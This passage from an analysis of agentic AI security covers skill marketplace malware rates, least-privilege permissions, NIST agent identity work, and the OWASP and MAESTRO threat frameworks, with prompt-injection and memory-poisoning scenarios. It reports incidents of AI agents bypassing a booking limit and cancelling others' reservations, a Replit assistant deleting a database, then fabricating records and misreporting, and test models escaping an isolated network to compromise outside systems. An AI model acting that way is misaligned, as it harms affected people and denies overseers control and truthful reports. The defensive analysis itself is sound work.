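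OpenClaw's default settings are still loose. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an August article in The Register, notes that version 2.0 stores users' secrets unencrypted and leaves its sandbox for untrusted code off by default. A careful user can now run OpenClaw much more safely than in January, but someone who accepts the default settings gets less of that improvement.

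### How many skills are dangerous

On 27 January Hughes also reported a study of agent skills, *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, then removed duplicates, near-empty files, skills not in English and those whose source had disappeared. Their scanner flagged at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of the remaining 31,132 skills, or 26.1%. Hughes's first report implied that the 26.1% applied to all 42,447, but a week later he gave the correct base, about 31,000.

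The scanner's definition of "vulnerability" matters more than the base. Liu and colleagues use the word for deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that could do harm even if nobody intended it, and they say their method can't reliably tell these apart. A skill can count as vulnerable because it doesn't specify the exact version of a package it relies on. In a check against 200 skills labelled by hand by two researchers, about 13% of the scanner's flags were wrong and it missed about 17% of the vulnerable skills, errors that roughly cancel in the total. Liu and colleagues put the true share between 23% and 30%. Only 5.2% of skills had patterns they considered high-severity and strongly suggestive of malice.

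Confirmed malware is rarer still. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a larger study that collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour. That is a minimum, because malware that activates only under certain conditions can escape such a test. But the rate in one registry can jump within days. The same paper reports Cisco's finding that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the registry at the time. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traced most of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it examined to a few large campaigns.

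Hughes went too far in the 10 February issue when he wrote that the 26% rate "isn't theoretical - it's actively exploited." The study covered two other marketplaces and predated the attacks on ClawHub. The ClawHub attackers mostly planted their own malware rather than exploiting other people's careless code.

Hughes's explanation of why skills are risky is better supported. Once a user approves a skill, it can read files, download code and open network connections without further approval. Liu and colleagues call this the consent gap. They cite a demonstration by researchers at Cato CTRL, in which a skill presented as a GIF maker downloaded and ran ransomware. If a clerk gives the office's AI assistant a skill for formatting refund letters, the skill can also reach the customer database, because it runs with the assistant's permissions.

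Hughes recommends scanning skills before installing them, but thinks most organisations don't. OpenClaw adopted scanning early by partnering with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware detectors. OpenClaw itself said the scans were "not a silver bullet", and *SoK* (2026) points out that they do not assess the meaning of a skill's metadata, the descriptive text supplied with the skill.

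In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how well scanning works. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, and 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments. Three scanners had each given a verdict on 61,990 of them and disagreed about 23,702, or 38%. Two reviewers also judged a sample from a smaller set of 276 skills by hand, without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. Because the set was small, these rates may not hold for the whole registry. They suggest that the wider scanning Hughes wants would still miss many bad skills, leaving owners to rely on limits to the access a skill inherits.

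### Narrower, shorter and separate permissions

OWASP recommends permissions that cover one task and expire soon after it, with a fresh authorisation for each action. For example, when a refund enquiry arrives, the company's software could issue a token that lets the assistant read one customer's record and reply to one address for ten minutes. Anyone who stole the token could read only that record, and only until the token expired. Ordinary software should set these limits from the details of the case. If the model requests its own permissions, an attacker who manipulates the model can make it request more.

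The assistant should also have its own identity, linked to the clerk or team it works for. The company can then see from the log that the assistant acted on the clerk's behalf, and can revoke the assistant's access without revoking hers. Hughes cited a system built by the password company 1Password as a model. Each agent in that system has an explicit identity and limited, revocable access, and the system pauses for human approval when an agent needs more access.

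Least privilege limits what the assistant can access, and OWASP's "least agency" also limits how much it may do on its own. An owner might let the assistant approve up to 30 refunds a day, each of no more than £20, without asking, and forbid it from starting new tasks suggested in emails. Restricting which files and tools it can access would not set these limits.

### What NIST proposed

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for comments on a possible project to show companies how to manage the identities of agents. Hughes wrote that NIST had finally acknowledged that agents "need their own identity and authorization frameworks." *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is more conservative than that, and proposes to apply existing standards to agents. Several of these standards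 address faults in OWASP's list. OAuth can issue narrow tokens in place of permanent keys. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, so that programs needn't share one. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts, which helps with offboarding.

Hughes's summary of the standards leaves out Next Generation Access Control, which Booth and colleagues single out as suitable for agents. It can change permissions in response to events and has delegation built in. The project is limited to agents inside a company, where the owner can see and control them. It would leave outside agents, such as a customer's own shopping assistant, for a later stage.

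The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. The centre has published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). But the notice for the talk still described the demonstration project as planned. Companies have a list of relevant standards but no worked example from NIST of how to combine them.

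### Do these controls fit agents?

A Cloud Security Alliance survey that Hughes reported in February concluded that identity systems designed for people are not ready to govern autonomous agents. This is true of much everyday practice. A company typically removes an employee's access when HR records their departure, and managers review permissions every few months. An agent may exist for ten minutes and never appear in the HR system.

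The objection is weaker against standards such as SPIFFE, whose designers had software in mind from the start. Even with these standards, it is unclear how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be predictable when a company deploys it. Booth and colleagues put this harder problem to the public as an open question. Issuing permissions task by task is a partial solution. It works well for refund enquiries, which resemble one another, but less well for an agent told to find out why sales fell in March.

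An agent can be misused even when its permissions are correct. In January Hughes endorsed the view that many damaging cases involve an agent doing something technically allowed, with results nobody intended. If the assistant is allowed to refund £20 at a time and someone fools it 30 times in a day, it pays out £600 without breaking a rule. The daily limit caps the loss at £600 but doesn't detect false claims.

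Permissions also depend on other systems to enforce them. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports a test in which the security firm Aikido ran OpenClaw with the model Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on a gym's booking system. The agent got round a seven-day booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another member's booking in two. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit a weakness or pick up a forgotten credential to reach its goal. Even if an owner follows the rule of least privilege and gives an agent only his own gym login, another member can lose her place if the booking system doesn't check whose reservation it is cancelling.

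## How the OWASP lists and MAESTRO sort the threats

When the office assistant leaks fifty customer records, the hidden instructions, the broad credential and the unchecked tool call all contribute. Security teams try to find such weaknesses before an attacker does, which is called threat modelling. In "Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely", an article in Resilient Cyber, Hughes explains it with four questions that the security specialist Adam Shostack made popular. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. OWASP's two lists for agents mostly help with what can go wrong. With MAESTRO, the team divides the system into layers before looking for threats.

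### OWASP's two lists

The longer list is in OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, released on 17 February 2025 and revised that December. It now has 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, with defences for each and short scenarios showing how an attack might go. In one, an attacker repeatedly tells a travel-booking agent that chartered flights are free, until the agent stores this in memory as a pricing rule and books flights without payment.

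A team can use a series of questions to find the threats that apply to its agent. The first is whether the agent works out its own steps, and the next is whether it relies on stored memory. The revision left an inconsistency in the text, which still explains why attacks through suppliers have no entry of their own, even though the table now includes them as T17.

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, is a shorter list of priorities. Hughes was one of its reviewers, and OWASP (2025) also credits Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, along with people from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute. The descriptions below condense Hughes's definitions in Resilient Cyber.

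| | Entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits delegated or inherited permissions to gain access |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's model, tool or plug-in turns out to be malicious or compromised |
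| 5 | Unexpected code execution | An attacker gets the agent to write or run harmful code |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false or hostile content in what the agent stores or retrieves |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker intercepts, forges or alters messages between agents |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One error spreads from agent to agent and grows |
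| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person who trusts the agent takes a harmful action on its advice |
| 10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its role and acts harmfully or deceptively |

The short list has no separate entry for at least two threats from the longer one: resource overload, in which an attacker exhausts the system's computing capacity, and repudiation, in which the logs are too poor to show what an agent did. OWASP recommends logging as a defence against some of the ten threats on the short list, but a team that works only from that list may treat logs only as a defence and not consider that an attacker could interfere with them.

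### Messages between agents, and people who trust them

Suppose the office assistant passes approved refunds to a separate payments agent. Their messages might follow Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that connects agents to each other, as MCP connects them to tools. If the payments agent doesn't check where a message came from, an attacker on the network could change the account number or resend a genuine £20 refund order fifty times.

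OWASP recommends digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, and unique session identifiers and timestamps, which let the recipient reject repeats. These ordinary network defences don't help if a hostile email has already fooled the assistant, because the assistant will sign the fraudulent order correctly. The payments agent also has to check whether the order makes sense, for example by comparing it with what the customer bought.

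Cascading failures can start with an accidental error. Suppose the assistant misreads a 30-day refund period as 300 days and saves that in notes shared with other agents. The payments agent starts refunding ten-month-old orders. A third agent, which forecasts spending, raises the refund budget to match, so the extra payments no longer stand out. Signatures would not have prevented this, because every message was genuine. OWASP recommends isolating agents from one another, checking their outputs and requiring human approval at some checkpoints.

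Hughes points out that human-agent trust exploitation is unusual because a person takes the final action. The assistant might tell a clerk that a customer has changed banks, and she updates the account details under her own login. Limits on the assistant's permissions can't prevent that. Hughes admits that the risk may seem "far fetched" and answers that developers already trust AI-written code without checking it, though he cites no study. OWASP's longer list separates this manipulation (T15) from overwhelming a reviewer with requests (T10). The distinction is useful because sending the clerk fewer requests would reduce overload but wouldn't reveal that a convincing claim is false.

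OWASP defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised" agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope. The examples Hughes relays include agents that collude, copy themselves or deceive people. The recommended defences are logging, monitoring, separate zones of trust and a quick way to contain an agent.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* after reviewing six older methods and finding each incomplete for agents. One of them, Microsoft's STRIDE, sorts threats into spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but sees four gaps in the older methods.

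The first gap Huang identifies in the older methods is autonomy, because an agent's actions are hard to predict and its goals may differ from its owner's. Second, the methods lack guidance on attacks against machine learning, such as corrupting the training data or copying a model by querying it. Third, they don't deal well with agents that collude or compete. The fourth gap concerns the whole system and includes the difficulty of auditing a model's decisions and the risk of compromised components from suppliers.

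Supplier risk isn't unique to agents, as the SolarWinds attack had shown years earlier. Huang also bases his comparison on his reading of the older methods rather than a test of them, and he gives no example of a team that modelled an agent with STRIDE and missed something MAESTRO would have caught.

| Layer | In the office assistant | One threat Huang lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
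| 2. Data operations | The customer database and stored notes | An attacker alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the loop and calls tools | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An attacker moves from one server to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and dashboards | Logs expose sensitive data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls and legal duties across all the other layers | An attacker corrupts the data that an AI security tool uses |
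| 7. Agent ecosystem | The working application, its users and other agents | A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one |

Huang lists 50 threats across these layers, 13 of them in the agent ecosystem, and five more that cross layers. In his example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure, reaches a running agent and plants malicious data in its data store. The model then takes in that data at its next update. A team using MAESTRO looks for threats within each layer and then between layers, rates them, plans defences and keeps monitoring.

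Hughes finds the layers particularly useful and mostly adds examples to them. For the framework layer, he cites a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that let remote attackers take over servers without logging in. CISA had listed the flaw as already being exploited. For the model layer, he notes that a company renting a model can see less of it than one hosting an open model, but that both are accountable for the model they use.

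Hughes goes further than Huang on compliance, arguing that nearly any risk from an agent could put a company in breach of its legal or regulatory duties. The leak of fifty customer records is a fair example. The EU's NIS2 rules on cyber security, for instance, require covered organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours of a major incident. But if nearly every threat belongs in layer 6, the layer describes a consequence and doesn't help a team tell threats apart. Huang's own list for layer 6 is too narrow. It mostly concerns AI agents used as security tools, so a company without any would find little there about its office assistant.

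Hughes concedes that it is "debatable if we need another threat modeling framework", but still calls MAESTRO, which a friend of his created, a great mental model. OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and recommends that practitioners take note of it. It didn't build its own list on MAESTRO, partly because MAESTRO also covers threats that aren't specific to agents, and partly because formal methods can put newcomers off.

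### The email attack under both schemes

| Step | OWASP Top 10 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text changes the assistant's task | Agent goal hijack | Agent goal manipulation (layer 7) |
| The assistant looks up fifty customers | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse | Agent tool misuse (layer 7) |
| Its reply carries the records to the attacker | Tool misuse | Data exfiltration (layer 2); data leakage (cross-layer) |
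| In the delayed version, it saves a hostile note | Memory and context poisoning | Data tampering (layer 2) |

The lookup fits two OWASP entries because the assistant uses a permitted tool and also uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. The overlap is more explicit in the longer list, which places "agent hijacking" under both tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6). This matters little to a team that wants a checklist, but it would make incidents hard to count by category, since two analysts could correctly file the same attack under different entries.

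The categories also share causes. Help Net Security reports that OWASP maps prompt injection to six of its ten entries. A company that reduced prompt injection would therefore lower several risks at once, which the ten separate headings could obscure.

MAESTRO's layers contain no entry for prompt injection, which is a serious omission for a method designed for agents. Huang mentions prompt injection only later in the article, as a threat to conversational agents with few constraints. The nearest entries are inputs crafted to fool a model (layer 1) and attacks on how a framework checks its input (layer 3). Neither plainly describes an ordinary sentence in an email that the model takes as an instruction.

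MAESTRO does better at covering what surrounds the attack. Its Layer 5 includes leaks through logs and dashboards. If the company's monitoring software records everything the assistant retrieves, the fifty customer records are also in the log, where technicians who shouldn't see them can read them. A team using the ten OWASP headings would find this leak less directly.

STRIDE can describe most of the damage. The leak is information disclosure, the attacker's access to other people's records is elevation of privilege, and the hostile note is tampering. STRIDE helps less with the cause, because the attacker sends a genuine email through the proper channel and doesn't alter anything in transit. Analysts who already know about prompt injection can add it to a STRIDE model in one line, but others could miss it whether they use STRIDE or MAESTRO's layers.

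### Are the threats new?

OWASP describes agentic threats as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats", which leaves open how many are new. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance takes a more practical approach and sorts OWASP's threats by what a company would have to do about them. Existing controls can address some threats, others require the company to expand its controls, and the rest need novel controls.

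Much of the Top 10 belongs in the first two groups. Companies already know how to sign messages, expire credentials, isolate untrusted code and pin software versions. Hughes says that many of the principles in his 2023 book on supply chains still apply to agents. Two recent attacks support him, since both would be familiar to anyone who has studied conventional software. Attackers released fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to a service, before adding a line that sent data out. In March 2026, users downloaded a compromised version of LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to reach language models, nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available.

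An old control can fail in a new setting, though. Cursor, a coding agent, ran commands from an approved list without asking the user. Researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker alter the agent's working environment so that approved commands did something harmful. The list then made the attack easier. The company would have to expand the control, such as by checking the environment as well as the command. The case for calling a threat new is strongest for goal hijacking, because developers have no defence against it equivalent to the parameterised query, which stops SQL injection.

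### Likelihoods and results

A company can't fix everything at once, so it needs to know which threats are likely. Huang tells users to rate the likelihood and impact of each threat but gives no figures for either. Small errors in these ratings can change which threat a company fixes first. Suppose the assistant's owner guesses that a hostile email has a 10% chance each year of causing a £50,000 loss, and a compromised tool a 1% chance of causing a £400,000 loss. The expected losses are £5,000 and £4,000, so the owner would fix the email threat first. If the tool's chance is really 2%, its expected loss is £8,000 and it should come first. Neither MAESTRO nor the Top 10 would help the owner choose between 1% and 2%.

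OWASP (2025) announced the agentic Top 10 as guidance "grounded in real-world attacks and mitigations". Its evidence has improved since then. OWASP (2026) used research on thousands of incidents for its separate 2026 list on language model applications. Its quarterly round-up for July to September 2026 also matches each incident to the agentic Top 10. The round-ups cover only selected incidents (six in the previous quarter), so they show that a threat is real but not how common it is.

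The fullest collection is OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers published in June 2026. Its cases cover nearly every category of agent risk, but 28 of the 53 projects it tracks are coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. Advisory counts partly reflect how hard researchers look and how openly a developer reports flaws, so they don't show which products are most dangerous, and they are even less useful to someone who owns an email assistant.

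The report also offers something closer to a decision rule. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* explains, a company places each agent on a scale of six types, from unapproved tools to custom agents it built itself, and compares this with four levels of governance. If the office assistant is custom-built but the company has set no limits on its autonomy, the two don't match, and the company should either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the assistant's permissions and autonomy until existing controls are enough. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's agent work, presented this simple choice partly as relief from OWASP's own guidance, warning that a steady stream of guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on the teams who have to use it.

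No one knows whether any of these schemes reduces incidents. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between companies that use them and similar companies that don't. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 language model list in two days, and three security tools had adopted its agent taxonomy by mid-2025, but these figures measure popularity.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can do damage without an attacker, although security lists usually focus on attacks. OWASP's June report describes a coding assistant at Replit that deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant then fabricated thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. OWASP argues that an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed this accident, so safety and security teams should work on them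 together.

Two disclosures in July 2026 involved more capable agents. OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of an isolated network and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which Claude models had compromised outside organisations. Huang (2026) compared the two disclosures within weeks in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, so this is an early account of the causes.

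He found that both sets of incidents involved all seven layers but had different origins. OpenAI's agents searched for a way out because the answers to their test were outside. Anthropic's prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Huang therefore classes the OpenAI case as an alignment failure, meaning the model pursued something its developers didn't intend, and the Anthropic case as an operational failure.

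The result for MAESTRO is mixed. It marked every layer in both cases, so it didn't distinguish them. Huang's useful finding came from comparing layers, which showed that the prompt's description of the network contradicted what the network allowed. Looking for such connections between layers is part of MAESTRO, although an investigator with a good timeline might have found this one without it.

His division between alignment and operations is also too simple. The configuration error explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why, when two Claude models recognised that their targets were real, one carried on and the other stopped.

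The best category for the OpenAI case is T7 in OWASP's longer list, misaligned and deceptive behaviours, which covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". But OWASP is inconsistent, because a fuller description later in the document begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection. In the Top 10, tool misuse fits the Replit deletion well. The July cases fit less well, because a rogue agent must be malicious or compromised under the list's definition, and a model that believes it is in a simulation is arguably neither.

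MAESTRO has a similar weakness. Huang said in 2025 that older methods missed misaligned goals, yet all six threats he listed for the model layer, layer 1, are attacks by outsiders. When he diagnosed the OpenAI model as misaligned at layer 1, he used a category that wasn't in his original list.

In December 2025, Hughes wrote that rogue agents are not something "traditional rule-based security measures can cover". Huang's analysis suggests that such measures can cover a good part of the problem. He would start by blocking all network access by default and generating the prompt and the firewall rules from a single file, so that they stay consistent. He estimates that the two cheapest controls on his list would have stopped every Anthropic incident and most of the OpenAI one. This is easy to believe for Anthropic, where the agents used a connection left open by accident, but harder to accept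 for OpenAI, because its agents broke through the only route out of the network that it hadn't already closed.
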